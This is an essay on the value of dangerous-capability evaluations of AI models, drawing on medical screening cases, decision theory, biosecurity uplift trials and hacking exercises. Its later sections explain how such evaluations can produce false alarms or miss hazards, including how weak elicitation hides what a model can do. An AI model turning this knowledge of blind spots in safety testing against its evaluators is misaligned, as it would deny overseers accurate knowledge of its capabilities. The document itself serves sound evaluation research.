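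HIV tests could also protect sexual partners, but only if people changed their behaviour. *Effects of HIV Counseling and Testing on Sexual Risk Behavior* (Weinhardt et al., 1999) combined 27 studies published between 1985 and 1997. People who tested positive and couples in which one partner was infected reduced unprotected sex more than untested people did. People who tested negative changed their behaviour no more than untested people. HIV drugs worked poorly for most of that period, so people who tested positive were probably acting largely to protect others.

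### Spinal muscular atrophy

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Without treatment, babies with the most severe form never learn to sit, and most die or need permanent ventilation before they are two. Doctors could offer only supportive care until US regulators approved the drug nusinersen in December 2016.

Two research groups began screening newborns before then. *Presymptomatic Diagnosis of Spinal Muscular Atrophy Through Newborn Screening* (Chien and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in Taiwan that tested 120,267 babies from November 2014 to September 2016. The first test flagged 15 babies, and a second cleared eight of them. The other seven had the disease. *Pilot study of population-based newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy in New York state* (Kraszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that began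 in January 2016. Of the parents asked, 93% gave permission. The researchers tested 3,826 babies and found one with the disease, whose genes pointed to the severe form. She joined a trial of nusinersen and had her first dose at 15 days old. At 12 months she was meeting all her developmental milestones.

That trial needed babies who had the genetic fault but no symptoms, and they are hard to find because most families first hear of the disease when a child falls ill. Doctors can test the younger siblings of a sick child, but screening can also find affected babies in families that had no warning.

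The results showed how much early treatment mattered. *Nusinersen initiated in infants during the presymptomatic stage of spinal muscular atrophy* (De Vivo et al., 2019) reported that when the 25 babies in the trial had reached a median age of nearly three, all were alive and 22 could walk without help. *Nusinersen versus Sham Control in Infantile-Onset Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Finkel et al., 2017) reported on a trial that treated babies after symptoms had begun, and only about 8% of the treated babies learned to sit independently. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ten of the 25 babies in the first trial had genes that usually lead to a milder disease, and researchers followed that trial's babies for longer. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

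The US government added the disease to its recommended newborn screening list in 2018. But some parents in the pilots may have learned about the disease early and been able to do little about it, either because there was no place in a trial for their baby or because the baby had a mild form that might take years to appear. The two pilots found only eight affected babies in total, so few families can have been in this position.

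Nusinersen was already in human trials when both pilots started, so the researchers had a specific reason to expect a treatment, although none had been approved. Screening for a disease that nobody was close to treating would have been much harder to justify.

### Type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A blood test can detect the antibodies involved months or decades before symptoms appear. About 75% of children with two or more of these antibodies develop the disease within ten years, compared with 10–15% of children with only one.

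For many years doctors could not delay type 1 diabetes, but they could make its onset less dangerous. Many children are diagnosed only after they develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. In the German screening study Fr1da, fewer than 5% of children had ketoacidosis at onset, compared with 20–30% of German children generally. These figures come from *Screening for diabetes mellitus type 1 in the pediatric general population* (Lechsner, Holl and Steger, 2026), an ethical analysis that draws on 92 publications. About 4,100 German children develop the disease each year. If all of them did as well as the children in Fr1da, cases of ketoacidosis at onset would fall from roughly 800–1,200 a year to about 200.

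National screening would probably do less well, because the families who joined Fr1da were unusually motivated. Screening at ages two and six also misses children who fall ill before age two, when the risk of ketoacidosis is highest. And the benefit may come from teaching parents to recognise the symptoms, which does not require a blood test. Public awareness campaigns in Italy, Australia, Turkey and Stuttgart have also reduced ketoacidosis.

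A drug called teplizumab later became available. It delays the onset of diabetes by two to three years, which strengthens the case for screening, though less than one might hope. Treatment requires 14 days of infusions, and about 14% of patients stop because of side effects. When Lechsner and colleagues wrote, regulators had not licensed it for children under eight, although screening programmes test children at two and six.

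Parents bear much of the burden in the meantime. In Fr1da, the parents of children with antibodies had raised depression scores, which returned to normal after about six months. Another study measured parents' anxiety directly and found it still raised after a year, at about the same level as in parents whose children already had diabetes. None of the studies measured anxiety in the children, which is a serious gap because children that young cannot consent and will grow up in a home where everyone knows the result.

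Lechsner and colleagues conclude that screening all children is not yet ethically justified outside research. They may be right about Germany, where paediatricians are already scarce, but Italy is introducing a national programme. The disagreement is partly about whether preventing emergencies is enough to justify screening when cheaper methods might prevent some of them.

### Whether people act on what they learn

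People who learn about a risk may not act on it, though advocates of testing often assume they will. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands et al., 2016) combined 18 studies in which researchers told people their genetic risk of a disease that they could make less likely by changing their habits. It found no significant effect on smoking, exercise, drinking, sun protection or attendance at screening, and at most a slight improvement in diet. People did not become more anxious or depressed. Much of the evidence was of low quality, so a small effect is still possible.

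This result may differ from the HIV and diabetes results because people had to do very different things in each case. A smoker who learns about a genetic risk has to give up cigarettes, which most smokers already know are dangerous. The parents in Fr1da had to remember a short list of symptoms and call a doctor if they saw them. Blood bank staff routinely discarded every infected unit, so they did not have to persuade anyone. Information seems to help most when a specific response is ready and does not depend on willpower. With if-then commitments, AI developers try to arrange such a response in advance.

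### When follow-up capacity is short

Even when a good response exists, it may be in short supply. The NHS-Galleri trial in England tested whether a blood test for more than 50 types of cancer would help people aged 50 to 77. It randomly assigned 142,250 people to have the test every year or to receive only usual care. The trial missed its main goal of reducing the number of cancers diagnosed at a late stage. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that between 46% and 58% of positive results were correct, depending on the year. Everyone with a positive result needed further investigation at hospitals that were also seeing other patients.

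*Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnostic delays among those other patients in the eight English regions that took part in the trial and the 13 that did not. It covered about 1.9 million referrals for suspected lung, head and neck, or upper gastrointestinal cancer. A delay meant waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear.

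In the first six months, the share of delayed patients rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the difference was 3.4 percentage points. It grew to 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that. The likely reason, Ranji explains in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, is that scanners and specialists are limited, so everybody waits longer when a new test sends more people for investigation.

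The mechanism is plausible, but the trial's first round produced only 722 positive blood tests, which can hardly account for the whole effect. Referrals in the participating regions rose by about 24 per 100,000 people, or several thousand in total if around 20 million people lived there. Publicity about the trial may have sent more people to their doctors, or the regions may have differed in some way that the adjustment missed. Most of the gap also came from improvement in the other regions. Mann and colleagues measured waiting times, so nobody knows whether any patient came to harm.

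One remedy is to plan the follow-up before testing starts. Khoo, Thong and colleagues (2026), in *The Current Perspective, Ethical Considerations, and a Position Statement*, want Malaysia to screen newborns for severe immune deficiency and send any baby with an abnormal result directly to a specialist, skipping the outpatient queue. This makes sense for a rare disease that kills within a year. It would not work for a test that produces thousands of positives, because the specialists would soon have a backlog too. A similar backlog could form if an AI evaluation found many software flaws and only a few engineers could check and repair them.

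### Which benefits carry over to AI

In these cases, testing helped without a cure in four ways. It protected third parties, gave people time to plan, helped researchers to build a treatment and taught them how the condition develops. (It also relieved some people's uncertainty, but this is mostly a benefit to the person tested, and a model is not waiting anxiously for its results.)

Protecting third parties is the benefit of medical testing that best carries over to AI evaluations. A developer that withholds a dangerous model protects others much as a blood bank does when it discards an infected donation, but the developer's protection may be temporary because a rival may soon build a similar model.

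How much a warning helps people plan depends on whether it leaves them time to carry out the plan. Parents can learn the symptoms of diabetes in an afternoon, and they usually have months or years before they need to recognize them. People who learn in their twenties that they will develop Huntington's may have decades to arrange their lives. In AI the warning may be much shorter. Suppose hospitals need a year to replace their vulnerable software, and a rival company will release a similar model in four months. A positive result would let the hospitals protect their most important systems, but most of the work would still be unfinished when the attacks began. An evaluation that detects an earlier stage of the capability would help them much more, even if it were less accurate.

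The spinal muscular atrophy pilots are the best precedent for using a test to develop a treatment. Researchers who develop safeguards need dangerous models to try them on, much as the nusinersen trial needed babies without symptoms. An evaluation identifies a suitable model, and its tasks can then measure whether a safeguard works. But nusinersen already existed when screening found patients who could enter a trial of it. An AI evaluation will contribute little to a safeguard if nobody has a promising method to try, or if the developer will not let researchers who have one use the model.

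One benefit of testing without a cure, learning how a condition develops, applies only partly to AI. Researchers know how likely children with diabetes antibodies are to develop the disease because they followed such children for years. *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study* (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) used Enroll-HD, a study with 20,912 participants, to count suicides among people with Huntington's. AI evaluators can similarly track capabilities by giving the same tests to successive models, and the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of work to estimate how fast hacking abilities are growing.

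AI researchers will find it much harder to learn how often a capability leads to an attack, because there are few frontier models and developers may withhold the most dangerous ones. If a developer publishes a model's weights, harm may occur on computers that no researcher can observe. The best evidence would probably come from models that developers offer through their own services, where they can see what users attempt, but those models have the most safeguards.

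## When a test result is worth having

Most of the benefits in these medical cases came from someone acting differently because of a result, as when blood banks threw away infected donations. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) stated the general rule in *The Private and Social Value of Information*: "Information is of value only if it can affect action." Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate this value.

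### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out with a test result than without it. Suppose someone has to choose one action from a list and can run a test first. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. EU(a | e) is the same average once the person has seen result e, and "max" picks out the best action available. Then:

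Value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term is the average value of the best action after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. The second term is the value of the best action chosen without the test.

If the test is free, this quantity is never negative, and it is zero when no result would change the action. The proof is short:

1. Call the best action without the test A. Its expected utility today equals the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are.
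2. The person can still choose A after seeing any result, so the best action at that point is at least as good as A.
3. Averaged over all the results, choosing after the test is therefore at least as good as choosing A now.
4. If A is still the best action after every result, the person does A either way. The two terms are equal and the test is worth exactly zero.
5. If some result that could really occur makes another action strictly better, the person gains when it occurs and loses nothing otherwise, so the test has positive value.

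The British statistician I. J. Good published this theorem in 1967, in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse, who might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know much more about the race. Under one theory of probability, the odds calculated from either set of evidence are correct relative to that evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the odds based on more evidence. Good answered that a better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well as a less-informed one. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) shows that the Polish logician Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

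Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must be free, and running it must not alter the thing tested. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. The person must also have definite probabilities and be certain that they will revise them correctly and then choose the best action.

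### A release decision

Suppose releasing a model would bring 5 units of benefit but do 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. Withholding it brings neither. If the probability that it is dangerous is p, releasing it has an expected value of 5 − 100p, so the developer should release it if p is below 5% and withhold it if p is higher.

Now suppose p is 2%. Without a test, the developer should release the model and can expect to gain 3 units. With a perfect test, it has a 98% chance of finding the model harmless and gaining 5 units, and a 2% chance of finding it dangerous and withholding it. That averages 4.9 units, so the test is worth 1.9. The test changes the decision only when the model is dangerous, and there it avoids a net loss of 95 units.

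The same perfect test is worth more or less to other people, depending on what they can do with the result.

| Who decides | Without the test | If the model is dangerous | If it is harmless | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that follows the result | Release | Withhold | Release | 1.9 |
| A developer that will release regardless | Release | Release | Release | 0 |
| A developer whose rival will soon catch up | Release | Withhold | Release | 0.7 |
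| Defenders, after the weights are public | Defend | Defend | Do nothing | 0.98 |
| Defenders who act only on a warning | Do nothing | Defend | Do nothing | 1.18 |

A developer that will release the model regardless of the result gets nothing from the test, however accurate it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that the practical value of dangerous capability evaluations depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override an accurate result.

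The third row assumes that a rival will soon release a similar model, so withholding this one prevents only 40 of the 100 units of harm. Subtracting the 5 units of lost benefit leaves 35, and 2% of 35 is 0.7. If withholding prevented less than 5 units, the developer would do better on these figures to release even a model it knew to be dangerous, and the test would have no value for the release decision. This is the rule against screening without a treatment, expressed in numbers. The rule applies only when the mitigation is very weak, because a delay that prevents a small part of the harm can still give the test some value.

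In the last two rows the weights are already public, so nobody can withhold the model, but defenders such as hospitals can spend 1 unit on repairs that cut the harm by 60%. At a 2% risk the repairs prevent 1.2 units of expected harm, so they are worth buying even without a test. The hospitals' expected loss is then 1.8 units, with 1 for the repairs and 0.8 for the remaining harm. With a perfect test they would buy the repairs only if the model was dangerous, which lowers the expected loss to 0.82 units and makes the test worth 0.98.

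In this case, the test's gain comes entirely from not buying repairs against a harmless model, because the expected harm is 0.8 units with or without the test. But many hospitals would probably not spend money on an unconfirmed 2% risk. If they would do nothing without a warning, their expected cost without the test is 2 units. The test is then worth 1.18 units, and the gain comes from preventing harm.

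A test that is useless to a developer can still be worth running if the developer passes the result to people who can act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluation results already guide a broad range of decisions, including whether to investigate further. Considering only the choice between releasing and withholding a model will therefore usually underestimate a test's value.

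### When a test is worth its cost

Real tests take money and staff time, so a positive value isn't enough to justify running one. The value depends on p, how likely the danger seemed before the test. Below 5%, the developer in the example would release the model by default, and a perfect test is worth 95p units because it prevents the release of a dangerous model. Above 5%, the developer would withhold the model by default, and the test is worth 5(1 − p) units because it allows the release of a harmless one. The value peaks at 4.75 units when p is exactly 5%, where the developer has no reason to prefer releasing or withholding the model.

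Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient or simply start treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worthwhile only between the two. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

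For the AI developer, the "treatment" is withholding the model. If a perfect test costs 0.95 units, the thresholds are 1% and 81%. Colleagues whose estimates of the danger range from 2% to 50% would disagree about whether to release the model, but they should all agree to test it first.

A weaker mitigation narrows this range, as do errors in the test. When a rival will soon catch up and withholding prevents only 40 units of harm, the lower threshold rises from 1% to about 2.7%. A developer that put the risk at 2% should then release the model without testing it. If withholding prevented nothing, the test would not be worth its cost to that developer at any probability.

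When the possible harm is catastrophic, a careful developer tests mainly in order to be able to release. Suppose a dangerous model would do 10,000 units of harm rather than 100. The developer should then withhold any model with more than a 0.05% chance of being dangerous. If that chance is 2%, it would withhold by default, and a perfect test would be worth 4.9 units, all of it from releasing models that turned out to be harmless. A developer that would release an untested model anyway gains far more from the test, about 200 units, because the test would prevent it from releasing a dangerous model.

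All these figures are invented, and real developers don't have numbers this definite. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so even after a good test the probability of danger would be partly a guess. The calculation is still useful when the answer doesn't depend much on that guess, as with the colleagues who disagree about the risk but should all want the test.

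### When free information does harm

Good's theorem describes one person making a choice that nobody else responds to. Hirshleifer worked out what can happen when other people learn the result. In his model, each person in a community holds claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims but cannot grow more corn. Someone who secretly learned that the harvest would be good could sell their bad-harvest claims, which were about to become worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200, entirely at other people's expense. If everyone learned the same news, prices would adjust at once and everyone would keep what they had, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

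Public news can even leave people worse off. Suppose some farmers do well in wet years and others in dry years. They can insure each other by trading before the season starts. Once everybody knows the year will be wet, nobody will insure the farmers who needed a dry one. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people in this position would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. But when people in the model could also change what they produced, public news became useful, because they could invest in whatever would be profitable.

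If a developer announces that its model can break into a computer system that many hospitals use, insurers may refuse to cover those hospitals. If the hospitals can't fix the system, the announcement mostly changes who bears the losses, and hospitals that are attacked are left without cover. If they can fix it, the announcement also reduces the total loss.

Attackers may also react to a published result, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. These are reasons to be careful about publishing, but they don't count against running the test if the developer can share the result only with people who will use it well.

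Hirshleifer worried that people would spend too much on private information because they could profit from it at other people's expense. With dangerous capability evaluations, the usual problem is probably that developers spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the developer in the release example receives all 5 units of benefit but bears only 10 of the 100 units of harm. A perfect test is then worth 0.1 units to the developer and 1.9 to everyone combined. If a positive result would also bring bad publicity or lawsuits, the developer may prefer not to know. That preference would be rational for the developer, but it shouldn't persuade anyone else that the test is an exception to Good's theorem.

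Someone's own future behaviour can also make information harmful. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied people who give too much weight to the present and cannot bind themselves to a plan. For example, suppose smoking gives a person 5 units of pleasure now and does either 8 or 14 units of harm later, with equal probability. Planning ahead, they would choose not to smoke in either case. But when someone offers them a cigarette, they count future harm at half its size. If they don't know which figure is right, they expect 11 units of harm, count it as 5.5, and refuse. If they learn it is 8, they count it as 4, smoke, and end up 3 units worse off. Learning it is 14 changes nothing, because they would have refused anyway. On average, the free information leaves them 1.5 units worse off.

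An AI company could be in this position if doubt about how dangerous a model was were the only thing keeping it from releasing the model. It might learn that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, though still too dangerous to release, and then release it under commercial pressure. I suspect this is rare.

Ignorance usually makes a release easier, since most companies build models to release them. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and those most at risk ate significantly more as a result. Their ignorance gave them an excuse, and a company that avoids testing a model before release has much the same excuse. Carrillo and Mariotti's finding also depends on people being unable to commit to a plan. A company that makes an if-then commitment and keeps it can learn the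 test result and still act as it planned.

People may also misread a result. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth proves that someone who is unsure whether they will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. This exception fits AI better than the others. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) warn that an evaluation can make a model appear safe when people draw conclusions beyond what it measured. Suppose a developer would have withheld a model out of caution, but runs a weak test, finds nothing and treats this as proof that the model is safe. It would have done better without the test. Developers can guard against this by deciding beforehand what a clean result would justify, which has far fewer drawbacks than staying ignorant.

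A stranger exception arises when people give a probability as a range because they cannot settle on a single number. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a sealed urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. A friend draws a ball and reports only whether "the coin landed heads" and "the ball is black" match, meaning both are true or both are false. Before the report, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. If the friend reports a match, heads is now as likely as black, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. A mismatch also widens the range to 0 to 100%.

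Philosophers call it dilation when every possible result of a test would widen a person's range of probabilities. Suppose a bet wins 2 units on heads and loses 1 on tails. If the probability of heads is one half, the bet is worth half a unit on average. If either possible report about the coin would widen that probability to a range extending below one third, a cautious person who judges bets by the worst probability in the range will refuse the bet after either report. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) examined how such people can prefer to avoid free information, and Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that they are sometimes better off ignoring information even when it is relevant. AI evaluators do have imprecise probabilities, but an inconclusive test normally leaves the range about where it was, so dilation gives little reason to avoid evaluations.

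Finally, the knowledge itself may be unwelcome. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel more but can first find out for free who the villain is, which would spoil it. One reader replied that reading a spoiled novel is a different action from reading a fresh one, so the theorem would survive because looking changes the list of choices, but the person is right not to look whether or not that reply succeeds.

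Many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the test for a similar reason. A company doesn't have the same right to avoid bad news about its model, but the people it warns may still avoid thinking about a danger they feel unable to reduce. The University of Zurich's *The Comfort of Not Knowing* describes an experiment with 2,031 people in India, who could learn how much air pollution shortened lives in their district. Those who first saw a list of simple precautions, such as masks and better ventilation, were less likely to forget the figure afterwards. Hacking by AI is a less familiar danger than air pollution, but a warning to hospitals would probably also work better with a list of precautions.

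### Ngo's criteria and unforeseen decisions

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (July 2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered four criteria for judging a proposed evaluation, and complained that proposals often failed all of them. Evaluators should be able to rigorously measure what they are testing for. The evaluation should give useful readings over a wide range of ability, so that people can extrapolate, rather than only showing whether a model has passed one threshold. It should focus on clearly worrying capabilities, such as hacking, and it should motivate a useful response.

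The last criterion is the closest to the value of information. Ngo thinks safety evaluations exist to create clear points at which people will act, and that someone who doesn't know what action an evaluation should prompt can often do more good by working that out. This goes beyond the formula, which takes the list of actions as given. If a developer would release its model regardless of the result, making the test more accurate leaves its value to the decision at 0, but persuading the developer to follow the result raises that value to 1.9.

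Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They propose that evaluators begin by writing down the proposed action, the alternatives and the exact claim that would justify it. Different actions need different evidence. One verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Choosing between two versions of a model requires comparable measurements of both. The proposal is based on the team's experience and doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. But it suggests that justifying a warning with a detection-only result takes less evidence than justifying a release with a clean one.

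One objection to Ngo is that nobody can list every decision a result might affect. In an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued that no scientific result will substitute for advocacy, and that findings need to come with recommendations and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation. Both can be right, since a result that doesn't persuade legislators may still change what a security researcher works on next.

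The formula can include decisions that nobody has foreseen. If there is a 10% chance that such a decision will arise, and the result would be worth 1.9 units when it does, this adds 0.19 units to the value of the test. Newborn screening pilots for spinal muscular atrophy are a real example, since they began before regulators had approved a drug.

But almost any measurement might turn out to be useful one day, so this argument can't justify an expensive test by itself. Evaluators can also often wait and test the model when the decision arises, probably with better elicitation, if the developer keeps a copy. Waiting only delays the result, which matters little if people could respond within a week. But if hospitals need a year to replace their software, it makes sense to run at least the cheap tests before anyone has agreed what to do about the results.

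## False positives and missed hazards

The tests in the release example never made mistakes, but real evaluations do. An evaluation gives a false positive when it reports a dangerous capability that the model does not have. It misses a hazard, which statisticians call a false negative, when it clears a model that does have the capability. (If the capability is real but nobody ever uses it to cause harm, the test was right, and the problem is overdiagnosis.)

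Counting false positives and missed hazards requires a way to check whether each result is correct. Doctors can often check a positive screening result with a better test, such as a biopsy. Evaluators have no such test for weapons results, so they use substitutes, most of which rely on expert opinion.

In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model and others only a search engine. Experts then judged how likely each plan was to work, without knowing who had used the model.

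The model met the study's criterion for expert-level instruction in all four domains, but it materially improved people's plans in only one, the radiological domain. If plan quality is the correct measure of the hazard, three of the four instruction results were false positives. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts who rated them could have been wrong. The standard for material improvement was also strict. The improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the rating scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. This standard produces few false positives but probably misses some real effects.

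Forecasts are another substitute. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. This prediction connects a test result to the risk of an outbreak, but it is still an opinion. Nobody has measured the error rates of a dangerous capability evaluation the way doctors measure those of a blood test.

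### The release example with an imperfect test

We can still work out how much errors would matter from the release example, which assumes 5 units of benefit, 100 units of harm, a 2% probability of danger, and a 5% threshold for withholding the model.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test for the danger has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have about a 14% chance of being dangerous.

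The developer should still withhold every flagged model, because 14% of them are hazardous and the break-even point is 5%. Across 1,000 models, withholding avoids a net loss of 95 units 16 times and gives up 5 units 98 times, for a total gain of 1,030 units, or 1.03 per model. A perfect test would gain 1.9 per model. False alarms account for 0.49 of the 0.87-unit difference, and missed hazards account for the other 0.38.

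The table compares this test with one that raises more false alarms and one that misses more hazards.

| | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 50% | Sensitivity 40%, specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms per 1,000 models | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms per 1,000 models | 98 | 490 | 98 |
| Missed hazards per 1,000 models | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 14% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
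| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Best response to an alarm | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Value of the test | 1.03 | 0 | 0.27 |

With a specificity of 50%, an alarm raises the probability of danger only from 2% to 3.2%. The developer should still release the model, so the test is worth nothing. A developer that withheld every flagged model would end up 0.93 units per model worse off than if it had never run the test. On these figures, an alarm should change the decision only if specificity is above about 69%.

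A developer can therefore be right to act on every alarm even when it knows most of them are false. If a withheld model later turns out to be harmless, that does not show that withholding it was a mistake.

### Question sets and laboratory trials

The best evidence on false positives comes from biology, where researchers have compared question sets with what people can do in a laboratory. One well-known set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

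Other tests give similar results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its tests, found that the best models scored up to 60% above people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. Every leading model the institute tested beat experts at troubleshooting experiments. If evaluators raised an alarm whenever a model outscored experts, they would raise one for practically every new model.

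Novices also do much better on question sets when a model helps them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

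Laboratory results have been different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, with 153 people. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory learning the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials and no teacher. The models had their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

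The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That reading is reasonable, and it would mean question sets give many false positives when evaluators use them to predict what a novice can do at a lab bench.

But this trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

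The partial results favoured AI. About 69% of people with AI kept a cell culture alive to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a fivefold effect but provides little evidence for or against a twofold one.

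The AI models may also have been a bigger obstacle than the laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' notebooks and chats from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as ordering the correct fragments. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that the problem was hands-on skill. But 27 had used the wrong fragments and four more the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

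Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The cell culture result partly supports this, since the researchers had expected novices to find that task very difficult. Both articles come from SecureBio, which helped write the virology questions and has some stake in their validity.

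Recent evidence also supports the other side. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it, and a novice may not know which hint to give.

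A laboratory trial could confirm an alarm from a question set, but it is slow. METR reports that one trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and that four new frontier models launched while it was under way. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and tightening safeguards if a trial finds a problem. Tightening safeguards later only works if the developer can still change the model after releasing it, which rules out models with open weights.

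### Hacking exercises without defenders

Cyber ranges can also produce false positives when they have no active defenders. On a real network, security staff watch for unusual activity, disconnect infected machines and change stolen passwords. In a range without them, a model can make thousands of clumsy attempts and nobody will stop it.

Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and on a defended network each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attack down. A model that always succeeds on an undefended test range would get through the defended network only about 21% of the time. Whether the test result is a false positive depends on the threat. A spy trying to break into one particular ministry would probably fail, but a criminal gang that attacked 1,000 hospitals with similar defenses would get into about 210 of them.

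Trials with human hackers have the same problem with low success rates as the biology trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of attacks to complete, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical backgrounds. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant.

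The models in that trial also refused some requests from half of the people using them. To learn what a thief could do with the weights, a developer would need to rerun the trial with a low-refusal version, which might help people more.

### Why a failed test proves little

Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one set of hacking tasks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory error. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions around a model), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

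Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. Their argument has four steps:

1. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much.
2. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not draw the ability out.
3. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything.
4. Therefore, a failure does not show that the model lacks the ability.

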